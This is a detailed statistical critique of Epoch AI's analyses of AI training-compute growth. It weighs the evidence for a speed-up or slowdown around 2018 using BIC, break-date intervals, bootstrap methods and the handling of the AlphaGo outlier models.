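Cancer statisticians face the same choice when they look for kinks in disease rates. *Data Dependent Selection (DDS)*, a help page for the US National Cancer Institute's trend-fitting program Joinpoint, lists a variant called BIC3 with a harsher penalty than plain BIC. The institute found that BIC3 performs much like a permutation test, an older, slower method based on simulation. But a harsher penalty makes small changes easier to miss. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a rule that draws on both versions in *Data-driven choice of a model selection method in joinpoint regression*. Epoch AI's count for the kink is therefore unusual but defensible. The near-tie under the usual count is a reason not to treat Epoch AI's result for notable models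 as evidence against a speed-up.

### Why a kink is hard to date

Even if growth certainly changed, a kink leaves little trace of when it happened. Suppose compute grew 6.9x a year before the kink and 4.2x afterwards, which is roughly what Epoch AI found for frontier models. (The 6.9x covers models released up to June 2020, so growth before 2018 was probably somewhat faster.)

A line with its kink in January 2018 and a line with its kink in January 2019 are identical until 2018. During 2018, the first grows at the new rate of 4.2 times a year while the second continues at the old rate of 6.9, so by the end of the year the second is higher by a factor of 6.9 ÷ 4.2, or 1.6. After that they run parallel. Moving the kink by a year therefore shifts the line by at most a factor of 1.6, and refitting the slopes and starting level reduces the difference.

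Most compute estimates aren't accurate enough to show such a shift in any single model. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives its "Confident" estimates as accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" ones within a factor of 30. The models' actual sizes also vary. The cross-validation error of 0.51 suggests a typical frontier model is about 0.7 OOMs, or a factor of five, away from the kinked line.

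Averaging over many models helps, but not enough to identify the exact year. If 90 models were spread evenly over 14 years, with this amount of scatter and a kink in the middle, placing the kink a year too late and refitting the line would raise the expected squared error by only about 0.5%. Misplacing the kink by three years would raise it by about 3%, which is roughly where a standard 90% interval would begin to exclude the date.

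A jump is easier to date than a kink because models just before and after it have visibly different levels of compute. According to Hansen, the error in the estimated date of a jump shrinks in proportion to the number of data points, while the error for a kink shrinks only with the square root of that number. Halving the error therefore takes twice the data for a jump and four times the data for a kink.

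A break is hardest to date when the true trend has a kink (a change in slope without a jump) but the fitted model also allows for a jump. *Robust inference for threshold regression models* shows that the error then shrinks with the cube root of the number of data points, so halving it takes eight times the data. Epoch AI also got a less precise date for frontier models, excluding the AlphaGo systems, when it allowed for a jump. The interval widened from 34 months (October 2016 to August 2019) to 69 months (September 2014 to June 2020).

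Hansen shows that errors in the estimated date of a kink are correlated with errors in the estimated slopes (here, the growth rates), even in large samples, whereas for a jump the two become independent. An analyst who fixes the kink at 2018 and then calculates an interval for growth since then therefore leaves out part of the uncertainty.

### Intervals for the date

The simplest confidence interval is the estimated date plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. This works badly for kinks unless the sample is very large, because the squared error doesn't rise in a smooth, symmetrical curve on either side of the estimated date.

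Hansen recommends test inversion. For every candidate date, the computer calculates how much worse the fit is than at the best date:

F(T) = n × (RSS at T − lowest RSS) ÷ lowest RSS

The interval contains all the dates for which F is below a cutoff. For a 90% interval, the textbook cutoff is 2.7, and in the debt example a bootstrap raised it to 3.3. The interval for the debt threshold ran from 31% to 70% of GDP. Since 70% was the highest threshold Hansen had tried, the data hardly limited how high the threshold could be.

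Hansen tested several kinds of interval on 10,000 artificial datasets for each of eight sizes of kink. Because he had generated the data, he knew the true threshold and could count how often each kind of interval contained it.

| Method for a 90% interval | How often it contained the true threshold |
|---|---|
| Estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors | 67–75% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 91–99% |
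| Inverse percentile bootstrap | 33–81% |
| Test inversion with a bootstrap cutoff | 87–91% |

Epoch AI used a percentile bootstrap, which sorts the estimates from all the resamples and cuts off the same share at each end. The inverse version flips this interval around the original estimate. In Hansen's simulations, percentile intervals were if anything too wide, especially for weak kinks. That is mildly reassuring about Epoch AI's dates for a kink, although Hansen's bootstrap kept the debt figures fixed and randomised only the residuals, whereas Epoch AI resampled whole models.

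Epoch AI's method of resampling data points has a more basic problem if the break is a jump. *Change-point in stochastic design regression and the bootstrap* shows that this and the other standard bootstraps are inconsistent for the date of a jump, so their intervals don't become correct even with unlimited data. The few models just before and after the jump determine its date, and a resample leaves out any given model about 37% of the time. The paper proposes two other schemes that are consistent.

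An analyst can get a valid confidence interval for the date of a break without knowing whether the break is a kink or a jump. *Robust inference for threshold regression models* (2017) shows that a suitable test for the date has the same cutoffs in both cases. It recommends test inversion with a bootstrap, much as Hansen does.

A smaller difficulty is that Epoch AI labels October 2016 to August 2019 an 80% interval in its article's main text but a 90% interval in the table. An 80% interval should miss the true date one time in five, rather than one in ten for a 90% interval, so the label affects how seriously to take dates just outside the interval.

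### Related models

Many of the models in Epoch AI's data aren't independent evidence, but its bootstrap draws them one at a time as if they were. A developer often trains several versions of a system on the same machines, and whoever estimates their compute is likely to make the same mistake about all of them. For example, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero both came from DeepMind in the same year, and if DeepMind hadn't pursued that project, both points would be missing.

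Suppose 90 models come in 30 families of three, and the deviations from the trend within a family have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating an average, the 90 models carry only as much information as 45 independent ones, and a correct interval is about 1.4 times as wide as the one an ordinary bootstrap gives. An analyst can allow for this by resampling whole families instead of single models. Restricting the sample to the ten largest models introduces another dependence, because whether one model qualifies depends on how large the others are.

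Conditions that last for several years, such as a chip shortage or an investment boom, push all the models of a period to the same side of the trend. Random resampling breaks up these runs, so it understates how easily they could be mistaken for a kink. Hansen's bootstrap also ignores dependence over time, which he thinks is probably why most of his recommended intervals have slightly less than 90% coverage.

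Statisticians have developed better methods for simpler problems. *Bootstrapping confidence intervals for the change-point of time series* (2007) covers a single change in the average level of a series. Its confidence interval widens with more noise and narrows with a larger change, and its measure of noise accounts for correlation between neighbouring observations. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for multiple change points based on moving sum procedures* (2021) covers several such changes, and in its simulations the intervals contained the true dates about as often as they should. Neither method applies directly to a change of slope among models released at irregular intervals.

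A bootstrap also holds the analyst's decisions fixed, including the definition of a frontier model, the first year of data and the shape of the break. Epoch AI says that the date and growth rates are sensitive to whether it includes the AlphaGo systems and allows for a jump. An interval from any one of these analyses doesn't account for the differences between their results.

### Filling gaps and predicting the future

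Epoch AI's other safeguard, cross-validation, catches lines that follow the noise in a sample too closely. A line that has a break only because of a few odd models will tend to poorly predict models left out of the fit. But Epoch AI doesn't say how it divided the models into ten groups, which matters for a trend over time.

Analysts usually split the data at random into models used to fit the trend and models used to test it. They can then predict the compute of a 2019 model from others released in 2018 and 2020, which only requires interpolation. The fitting data may even include a closely related model, such as AlphaGo Zero when AlphaGo Master is held out. A straight line and a kinked one can both do well on this test because both run through the middle of the same points.

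The two lines separate most clearly after the data end. If a straight line rises 5.3x a year and the last part of a kinked line rises 4.2x a year, then five years after they cross, the straight line predicts 3.2 times as much compute as the kinked one. Random cross-validation hardly tests this difference, because almost every model it leaves out has later models still in the sample. A forecasting test would fit both lines only to models released before a certain date, such as the end of 2020, and compare their predictions with the compute of later models.

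## Did growth speed up across all notable models?

The claim that growth sped up around 2018 rests on a single published test. In May 2024, Epoch AI fitted four trends to its 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010. A simple exponential gave growth of 4.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. An exponential with a kink, where the growth rate changes, fit best with the kink in December 2018 and growth of 5.6x a year after it. The published table doesn't give the growth rate before the kink, but Epoch AI separately reports 3.2x a year for notable models up to June 2020, so the earlier rate was probably a little over 3x.

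| Trend | Growth after the break | BIC relative to the simple exponential | Resamples preferring it | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | No break (4.1x throughout) | 0 | – | 3.27 |
| Kink, December 2018 | 5.6x | +6.2 | 42% | 3.27 |
| Jump, December 2018 | 4.6x | +9.5 | 46% | 3.28 |
| Hyperbolic | No break (rises steadily) | +2.7 | 24% | 3.24 |

The simple exponential has a lower BIC than all three alternatives, and lower is better. Cross-validation hardly separates the four fits, whose errors are within about 1% of one another. An error of 3.27 means a typical notable model is 1.8 OOMs from the line, a factor of about 64. A typical frontier model is within a factor of five of the frontier trend, so a change of slope is much easier to see among frontier models.

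Even if there was a kink, its date is very uncertain. The 90% interval runs from November 2013 to October 2023, which covers nearly ten of the fourteen years in the data. The interval for growth after the kink runs from 3.9x a year, slightly below the simple exponential's rate, to more than 100,000x.

That absurd upper limit comes from resamples with a very late kink. Growth of 100,000x a year multiplies compute by about 900, or 3 OOMs, from October 2023 to May 2024. With so much scatter, a few small models followed by a few large ones can produce such a slope. Epoch AI's minimum of ten models on each side of a break is a weak safeguard. In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) recommends leaving out the first and last 15% of the sample, which here would be 50 models at each end.

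If the trend line is allowed to jump in December 2018, growth afterwards is only 4.6x a year, not much above the rate for the whole period. Much of the apparent speedup could therefore be a single jump in the level of training compute.

### A low p-value and a worse BIC

The chi-squared test and BIC seem to disagree because BIC is much stricter in a sample this large. The chi-squared test gives p-values of 0.011 for the kink and 0.008 for the jump, which most researchers would call significant. But BIC adds a penalty of ln 333, or 5.8 points, for each extra parameter. The kink would have needed a p-value of about 0.0006 to have the best BIC.

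A more lenient score would have reversed the ranking. The Akaike criterion, which Lohn used alongside BIC for the largest models, charges only 2 points per parameter. By that standard the kink would beat the simple exponential by 5.2 points, the jump by 5.8 and the hyperbolic trend by 1.1. (These figures follow from the published BIC differences.)

The p-value should carry less weight because a computer searched for the break date. Hansen tested quarterly US GDP from 1960 to 2011 for a break and got a statistic of 27. With seven parameters and a date fixed in advance, that would mean a p-value of about 0.0003. Cutoffs that allow for the search raised it to 0.008. When he simulated data without a break to see how the test behaves in a sample of that size, the p-value rose to 0.106 and the break was no longer significant.

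In *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, Boldea and Hall (2025) recommend always getting the cutoff from a simulation like this, even where published tables exist. Epoch AI doesn't report such a cutoff for notable models.

The test for the kink seems to count its date as a parameter, so its p-value is less naive than one that treats the date as fixed. In Hansen's example on government debt, counting three parameters gave a result close to the simulated one. But the p-value also assumes that the 333 models are independent. If similarities between related models reduced the information in the sample by a quarter, the kink's test statistic would fall from 11.2 to 8.4 and its p-value would rise to 0.04. If they halved the information, the p-value would be 0.13.

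BIC therefore deserves more weight than the chi-squared test, which makes very little allowance for the search and for related models, in judging whether anyone has demonstrated a speed-up. BIC's stricter standard makes some allowance for both, though the exact BIC difference doesn't deserve much weight.

### One parameter more or less

The more usual penalty counts one parameter fewer for each break. With that penalty, the kink is practically tied with the simple exponential, and the jump is 3.7 points behind. The hyperbolic trend stays 2.7 points behind, because Epoch AI counted one parameter for it.

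If we give all four trends the same starting probability and treat the BIC differences as rough odds, the simple exponential (constant growth) has a probability of about 76% with Epoch AI's count. Switching to the usual count lowers that to 45% and gives the kink 36%.

Epoch AI later adopted a rule for near-ties in a comparison of Chinese and other language models, using data from January 2025. If two BIC scores differ by less than 2 points, Epoch compares cross-validation errors, and if those differ by less than 5%, it picks the trend with the fewest parameters. Applied to the notable models, this rule would select the simple exponential under either count. The rule is a sensible way to choose a line for a chart, but it selects the exponential here only because that trend is simpler, which adds no evidence that growth was constant.

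### Why 42% of resamples prefer a kink

The bootstrap draws each resample from the real data, so the resample keeps any bend in those data, including one that arose by chance, and adds noise of its own. The 42% is therefore not the probability that growth sped up. A bootstrap meant to test for a break would first generate data without one, as in Hansen's GDP example.

The hyperbolic trend is a check on this because fitting it doesn't involve searching for a date. From its BIC difference and one extra parameter alone, standard theory predicts that it should score better in about 26% of resamples. The actual share was 24%, so the bootstrap added almost nothing to what BIC had already shown. The same calculation predicts 29% for the kink, but the actual share was 42%. The excess probably arises because every resample involves a new search for the best date, and repeated or missing models create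 more accidental patterns for that search to find.

In the real data, the jump's BIC is 9.5 points worse than the simple exponential's. That is outside the 90% interval from the resamples, which runs from 13.1 points better to 9.0 points worse. So in at least nine out of ten resamples, the jump did better against the simple exponential than it did in the real data. This is a good reason to distrust the shares for both kinds of break.

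In its text, Epoch AI also singles out the hyperbolic trend as preferred in many resamples, although its table gives that trend the lowest share of the three. It does have the smallest BIC difference under Epoch AI's count and the lowest cross-validation error. If the hyperbolic trend were right, growth would have been speeding up gradually since 2010, without a particular change in 2018.

### Typical models before and after 2018

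Epoch AI's newer list of notable models, which runs to September 2025, suggests why the search returned December 2018. The medians below come from its individual entries.

| Year | Notable models with an estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 11 | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2016 | 15 | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2017 | 20 | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2018 | 24 | 1 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2019 | 38 | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| 2020 | 32 | 9 × 10²⁰ |

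The median notable model used less training compute in 2018 than in 2015, but the 2019 median was about 80 times the 2018 median. Because of this jump, any search for a single break would tend to place it at the end of 2018.

At least part of the rise comes from a change in which projects counted as notable, so it doesn't show that developers suddenly began to scale up faster. The list for August 2017 to June 2019 includes nine variants of one small language model, AWD-LSTM, none of which used more than 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. During 2019, large transformers from big companies joined the list, including Facebook's RoBERTa, Nvidia's Megatron models and Google's T5, which used between about 9 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²² FLOP. A plateau followed by a leap also resembles a jump more than a kink, although the kink scores better on BIC.

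This evidence is only suggestive, because the newer list isn't the sample that Epoch AI tested in 2024. The medians are also uncertain in years with few models and a wide range of compute.

### Could the test have found a speed-up?

Epoch AI concludes that it "cannot rule out an acceleration", and a rough calculation supports that caution. A rise in growth from 3.2x to 5.6x a year at the end of 2018 would be a change of 0.24 OOMs a year. With 333 models spread evenly over the period and the scatter among notable models, the standard error of that change would be about 0.1 OOMs a year.

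A real speed-up of that size would typically give a test statistic below 10. A model with three extra parameters needs 17.4 to beat the simple exponential on BIC, so Epoch AI's comparison would usually select the simple exponential despite the speed-up. For the more complex model to be selected about half the time, the growth rate would have to rise by around 0.4 OOMs a year, for example from 3.2x to 8x a year.

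The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large and lasting speed-up, but it provides little evidence for or against one of the size that the best kink implies. Someone who already had good reason to expect faster growth after 2018 would not need to abandon that view because of this test, but couldn't cite the test as proof either.

### No re-test on later data

Nobody appears to have repeated the test on the 2025 or 2026 versions of the database. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to 428 notable models from the newer list and got growth of 4.7x a year, though the headline on the same page gives 4.4x. It didn't try fitting a kink or a jump, and it refers readers to the appendix of the May 2024 analysis for why it chose a straight line. Its estimate therefore assumes constant growth and isn't independent evidence for it.

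The comparison of Chinese and other models applied the same search for a break only to language models among the ten largest in each group. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard of current growth rates, gives a training-compute trend for frontier language models but not for notable models as a whole.

A re-test would have well over a year of additional models to help tell the lines apart. It would need to keep the definition of a notable model fixed, because a change such as a higher citation threshold could remove small academic models from some years more than from others, which might create or hide a bend.

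## Did growth slow among the largest models?

A straight line fits the trend for notable models well enough, but it fits the largest models badly. When Epoch AI repeated its four fits on frontier models, a trend with a break in 2018 fit much better than constant growth. It ran the comparison twice, once with every frontier model and once without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs from 2017 that had used far more training compute than anything before them.

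| Sample | Trend | Improvement in BIC | Cross-validation error | Date of break | Growth after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo | Straight line | – | 0.74 | – | 5.3x throughout (4.9–5.7) |
| With AlphaGo | Kink | 38 (23–56) | 0.63 | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) | 3.3x (2.8–4.1) |
| With AlphaGo | Jump | 44 (24–72) | 0.60 | June 2018 (December 2016 to April 2019) | 4.4x (3.7–5.3) |
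| Without AlphaGo | Straight line | – | 0.53 | – | 5.3x throughout (4.9–5.7) |
| Without AlphaGo | Kink | 21 (9–39) | 0.51 | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) |
| Without AlphaGo | Jump | 19 (7–42) | 0.54 | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) | 4.8x (3.8–6.0) |

The brackets show bootstrap intervals, which the tables label 90%. Lohn counted a BIC lead of 5 to 10 points as strong evidence, and the smallest lead here is 19. A break scored better than a straight line in every resample, for both shapes of break and in both samples.

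The frontier data are also strong evidence against a steady speed-up. The hyperbolic trend scored 37 points worse than the straight line with the AlphaGo systems and 39 points worse without them, and it was not the better fit in any resample. Its cross-validation error was more than a third higher in both samples. This is the most secure of the frontier findings because it doesn't require searching for a break date or depend on whether the AlphaGo systems are included.

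Epoch AI doesn't publish the growth rates before the break, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. If frontier models appeared at an even pace from 2010 to May 2024, then in the fit with a break at January 2018, growth slowed from about 7.3x to 3.3x a year with the AlphaGo systems included, and from about 6.3x to 4.2x without them. Leaving out these two of about ninety models roughly halves the change in slope, from 0.34 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year.

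### A large lead from a modest slowdown

A slowdown from 6.3x to 4.2x is too small to produce a 21-point lead on BIC by itself. If the scatter were the same throughout, a kink of that size would reduce the squared error by 6% or 7%. Epoch AI's penalty for a kink appears to cover three extra parameters, and with 96 models the squared error must fall by about 13% to offset that penalty. Based on the change of slope alone, the straight line should have had the better BIC.

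With the AlphaGo systems, the expected fall in squared error is about 17%, which would give a lead of about 4 points, compared with the published lead of 38 points.

Cross-validation is consistent with these calculations. With the AlphaGo systems included, the error fell by 15%, whereas a 38-point lead would imply a 43% fall if the scatter were constant. The mismatch is about as large when those systems are excluded.

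The most likely explanation, as the odd parameter count already suggested, is that Epoch AI's broken trends allow a different amount of scatter on each side of the break. If half the models in the sample without AlphaGo came before the break, the published scores fit a typical distance from the line of about 0.9 OOMs before 2018 (a factor of eight) and 0.4 OOMs afterwards (a factor of 2.5). This explanation is inferred from the tables, but it reproduces both scores with plausible numbers.

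If it is right, much of the BIC lead comes from frontier models scattering less around the trend after 2018, which is a real change but not a slowdown. The evidence for slower growth is then good but not overwhelming. When the scatter is allowed to differ before and after the break, the change of 0.18 OOMs a year is about three standard errors from zero. Adjusting for the search over break dates gives a p-value of around 0.01, and the evidence would weaken further because models from the same family are not independent. Epoch AI's chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.00000015 because it tests the change in slope together with everything else that changed.

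Epoch AI's analysis of Google DeepMind's largest models is a reason for some caution. When it fitted the same trends to those models, the kink improved BIC by 26 points and the jump by 34, and a break again did better in every resample. But cross-validation error rose from 1.37 for the straight line to 1.42 for the kink and 1.50 for the jump, so Epoch AI kept the straight line. By that standard, the frontier jump without AlphaGo also fails, since its error rises from 0.53 to 0.54, while the kink narrowly passes.

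### Two programs from 2017

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. The first two were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, each of which used over ten times as much compute as any model before the pair. No model matched them until 2020, when Google published the chatbot Meena and OpenAI published GPT-3. The list runs to early 2024 and includes no other game-playing systems.

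AlphaGo Zero used about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Master. Its entry in *Compute-intensive models*, a public view of Epoch AI's database, gives 3.41 × 10²³ FLOP and a cross-check from the length of the games. DeepMind reported 29 million games of self-play. At 211 moves a game and 0.8 seconds a move, that is 4.9 billion seconds of play, spread over many machines. The compute estimate is consistent with this playing time if each machine performed about 7 × 10¹³ operations a second.

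The 0.8 seconds is an estimate. DeepMind reported 0.4 seconds a move for a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, and *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post written a few months after the paper, doubled that figure because the larger network had twice as many layers. If the real figure was lower, the machines had less time to compute, and the compute estimate should probably be lower too.

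Other estimates are lower. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* comparison implies about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and Lyzhov used 2 × 10²³. The type of arithmetic adds another uncertainty. The database lists the hardware as Google's first TPU, a chip built for 8-bit integer arithmetic, and Epoch AI counts low-precision integer operations the same as any others.

An error of this size can change which model holds the compute record, but it affects the frontier trend much less. GPT-3 used twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero by OpenAI's figure, but slightly less by Epoch AI's. On Epoch AI's figure, AlphaGo Zero kept the record for almost four years, until AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1-Jumbo in August 2021 with 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Halving the estimate for AlphaGo Zero would lower it by 0.3 orders of magnitude and still leave it far above its contemporaries.

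### How two points bend the line

The AlphaGo systems barely affect Epoch AI's overall growth rate, which is 5.26x a year with them and 5.30x without. They appeared about halfway through the period Epoch AI studied, and an unusually high point in the middle of a sample raises a fitted line without changing its slope much.

A break in 2018 changes this, because it puts the two AlphaGo systems near the end of the earlier segment, where high points make the fitted line steeper. Suppose 45 other models were released evenly over the eight years before 2018, with training compute growing 6.3x a year, and the AlphaGo systems were 100 times above that trend. Including them would raise the fitted rate to about 7.1x a year.

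The two segments of a kinked line meet at the corner. If including the AlphaGo systems raises that corner, the later segment needs a shallower slope to reach the models of 2024. From January 2018 to May 2024, growing 3.3x a year instead of 4.2x gives about a quarter as much total growth, so the line with the AlphaGo systems must start about four times higher to end at the same height.

Epoch AI's p-values imply that removing the two systems also adds about seven smaller models to the sample. These smaller models lower the start of the later segment, which makes later growth look even faster.

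Sevilla and colleagues provide an extreme example of the same effect. In an appendix, they split their large-scale models into two groups at AlphaZero's publication in December 2017. Training compute doubled every 3.0 months (16x a year) across the seven models up to that date, and every 8.7 months (2.6x a year) across the fifteen from then on. This apparent collapse in growth should not be taken at face value, because the earlier period lasted little more than two years, began with the first AlphaGo and ended with AlphaZero. The 16x is therefore largely the growth rate of one DeepMind research programme.

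With a jump, the fitted line can drop right after the AlphaGo systems, which it can't do with a kink. Epoch AI doesn't publish the size of its fitted jumps, but they are almost certainly downward, because in both samples allowing a jump makes later growth faster, which means that the later segment starts lower than it does with a kink.

It seems more likely that DeepMind ran a couple of exceptional projects in 2017 that nobody else was ready to follow than that training compute suddenly dropped across the industry in mid-2018. The fact that a trend with a jump scores better when the AlphaGo systems are included is therefore mostly a reason to treat those systems separately.

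### The date and the later rate

The best date for the kink is January 2018 whether or not the sample includes the two AlphaGo systems, but the date is much less certain without them. When they are included, the interval for the date runs thirteen months, from December 2016 to January 2018, which is almost exactly the period in which the two systems appeared. Removing them widens it to almost three years. Most of the apparent precision therefore came from two data points, and the remaining models are not enough to tell whether growth changed in 2017, 2018 or the first half of 2019.

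Like the longer interval, Epoch AI's other ranges could be either 80% or 90% intervals. In its appendix, Epoch AI describes all its bootstrap ranges as 80% intervals, but labels them all 90% in the tables below. If 80% is correct, a true 90% interval for growth after the kink, without AlphaGo, would run from about 3.4x to 5.1x a year instead of 3.6x to 4.9x. Its upper end would still be slightly below the straight line's 5.3x.

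The article is also inconsistent about which trend fits best when the sample includes the AlphaGo systems. In the main text it is the kink, with growth of 3.3x a year since 2018, but in a footnote it is the jump. The table supports the footnote, since the jump is 6 points better on BIC and has a lower cross-validation error. Without the AlphaGo systems, the kink is best in the text, footnote and table, but by less than 2 points on BIC. The rule that Epoch AI later adopted for near-ties would also select the kink, because its cross-validation error is about 6% lower than the jump's.

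This slip has made the later growth rate look more sensitive to outliers than it is. The main text gives rates of 3.3x a year with the AlphaGo systems and 4.2x without them. With the best-fitting trend for each sample, the rates are 4.4x and 4.2x, and Epoch AI's summary of about 4x a year is a fair description of both. The shape of the fitted trend affects the rate at least as much as the two outliers do.

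These results don't settle whether growth after 2018 was slower than the average of 5.3x a year for the whole period. Both fits with a kink put it below that average, with intervals whose upper ends are 4.1x and 4.9x. The fits with a jump are less clear, because without the AlphaGo systems the interval runs from 3.8x to 6.0x a year. Growth may therefore have continued at its old average rate after a one-off setback.

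Epoch AI's conclusion is hard to follow because Epoch reports a slowdown in the last decade, then says in the next sentence that it doesn't see evidence of slower growth at the frontier. Epoch presumably means that training compute for the largest models was still growing 4x to 5x a year in 2024, which is compatible with faster growth before 2018.

### Models that set a record

We might expect a strong slowdown to be obvious among the few models that used more compute than any before them. Sevilla and colleagues tested this in 2022, but the result is less clear than their text suggests. They write that the compute record doubled only once a year after 2015 if the AlphaGo systems are included, but their table shows a much smaller slowdown.

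| Record-setting models | Number | Doubling time | Growth factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2016 | 7 | 7.2 months | 3.2x |
| 2016 to 2022, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 7 | 8.5 months | 2.7x |
| 2016 to 2022, without them | 9 | 7.5 months | 3.0x |

A doubling time of one year means growth of 2x per year, not 2.7x. The table is more likely to be right than the text. It lists the trend as rising from 4 × 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP over the later period, which over six years is a doubling roughly every nine months. The same calculation for the fit without the AlphaGo systems, which starts from 10²¹ FLOP, gives a doubling time of just over seven months.

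But the table also has mistakes. For the fit without AlphaGo, it gives a median doubling time of 7.6 months with a 95% interval of 6.1 to 7.1 months, which is impossible. The interval for the slope, 0.3 to 0.6 OOMs a year, suggests that the upper end for the doubling time should be around a year. For 2009 to 2016, the table gives a slope of 0.4 OOMs a year, but its doubling time of 7.2 months corresponds to 0.5.

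The records provide little evidence with or without the two AlphaGo systems. When they are included, the interval for the later trend's doubling time is 2.3 to 19.3 months, or growth of between 1.5x and 37x a year. Leaving them out raises the share of the variation that the trend explains from 66% to 93%.

Sevilla and colleagues warn against drawing trends through record holders, because a few unusually expensive projects dominate the records. AlphaGo Zero, for example, kept several later models from counting as records, so the sample grows from seven to nine when AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are removed. A running top ten is less vulnerable, because one giant model takes up only one place.

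### Should the AlphaGo systems count?

Epoch AI left them out because it considers them atypical of modern machine learning. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its parameters according to how well they worked, and most of their training compute went into simulating games to produce examples.

AlphaGo Zero used far more hardware to play games against itself than to update its network. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates the self-play hardware for the smaller version of the program, which played 4.9 million games in 72 hours. DeepMind described one self-play machine with four TPUs, but at 0.4 seconds a move, a single machine could have made only 648,000 moves in that time, fewer than one per game. At 211 moves a game, self-play needed about 1,600 machines, or 6,400 TPUs. DeepMind used 64 GPUs and 19 CPUs to update the network's parameters.

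By the same arithmetic, the larger version needed about 5,700 TPUs for its 40 days of training. If it also used 64 GPUs for the updates, and a GPU did about as much work as a TPU, then the updates used just over 1% of the compute. Counting only the updates would put AlphaGo Zero at around 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than the roughly 7 × 10²¹ FLOP used by Google's 2016 translation system. AlphaGo Zero would then be a large model for its year, but not an outlier.

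It isn't clear that only the updates should count. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games that it played during the same run. But analysts don't usually add the compute used to produce the training data to a language model's total. People wrote most of that data, and where another AI model wrote some of it, the convention is unsettled. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises this question about large models that generate training text for smaller ones.

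There is also a statistical case for excluding the two systems. They came from one project, so they are closer to one observation than to two, and a claim about how the whole frontier grew shouldn't depend on DeepMind's decision to work on Go.

One argument for keeping them is that they fit Epoch AI's definition. Epoch AI chose to study the ten largest models by training compute, regardless of what a model is for or how it learned, and these were the two largest in the world. Leaving out the developer that used the most compute in 2017 would understate how much developers were willing and able to use that year. Sevilla and colleagues made this point in their paper, where by default they removed only models with unusually low compute because they were interested in the high ones.

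Epoch AI's reason for excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero also applies to systems it doesn't list as exclusions. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and AlphaStar learned *StarCraft II* from matches between its own agents. Epoch AI seems to have dropped the two AlphaGo systems because they were so far above the trend, with their training method as a supporting reason. Analysts often exclude outliers this way, but it means they choose the sample after seeing the results.

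The claim that reinforcement learning is untypical has become harder to defend since 2024. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Post-training then shapes how it behaves and solves problems. According to Epoch AI, most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use far more reinforcement learning in post-training, which led to "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering.

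Post-training compute then grew much faster than pre-training compute, increasing tenfold every four months according to one estimate cited by Epoch AI. At that rate, post-training compute starting at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and continuing at the same rate would then require multiplying total training compute. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that the pace couldn't last much more than another year. It also judged that GPT-5 had probably used less total training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

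Other sources describe the same shift. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up pre-training, which was then replaced by reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis, which analyses the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all the improvement came from post-training and more reinforcement learning.

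The current size of the share is much less certain, because developers rarely publish it. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's article, says that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed using more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the base model. The article calls this the only such disclosure in plain language. This second-hand report about a specialised model is a weak basis for estimating the share at the large laboratories. In February 2026, Epoch AI still described the data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin.

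During reinforcement learning, a language model spends much of its time writing attempted answers, as AlphaGo Zero spent its time playing games. Chips are less efficient at generating these answers than at pre-training. In a 2026 cost analysis, Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% during pre-training.

Leaving out the AlphaGo systems is still the better choice for the main estimate in the data Epoch AI tested, which end in May 2024. Reinforcement learning was then around 1% of a typical language model's training compute, so two programs that used nearly all of theirs on self-play were exceptions. An even better reason is that both came from one project, which is true regardless of what later developers did. Epoch AI was right to publish the estimate both with and without them, though a method that limits the influence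 of any single project would have avoided the need to fully include or exclude them.

Excluding the AlphaGo systems will be harder to defend if the test is repeated on data from 2025 or 2026. If the compute that a reasoning model uses to generate practice answers counts towards its training total, the compute that AlphaGo Zero used to play its training games should count too. Leaving out only the AlphaGo systems would lower the totals for 2017 but not for 2025, making growth since 2018 look faster than it was.

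## How does the choice of models change the result?

The overall growth rate of training compute for the largest models depends heavily on how "largest" is defined, but barely on whether the two AlphaGo programs are included. Epoch AI applied its 2022 definition to its 2024 data and found that compute grew 3.7x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.4x to 4.0x. When it defined the largest models as the top ten, it found growth of 5.3x a year. Over fourteen years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 100.

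### Four definitions of the frontier

| Definition | A model belongs to the frontier if its training compute is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score | At least 0.76 standard deviations above the average of models from about the same time, on a logarithmic scale | Depends on how many small models the database contains |
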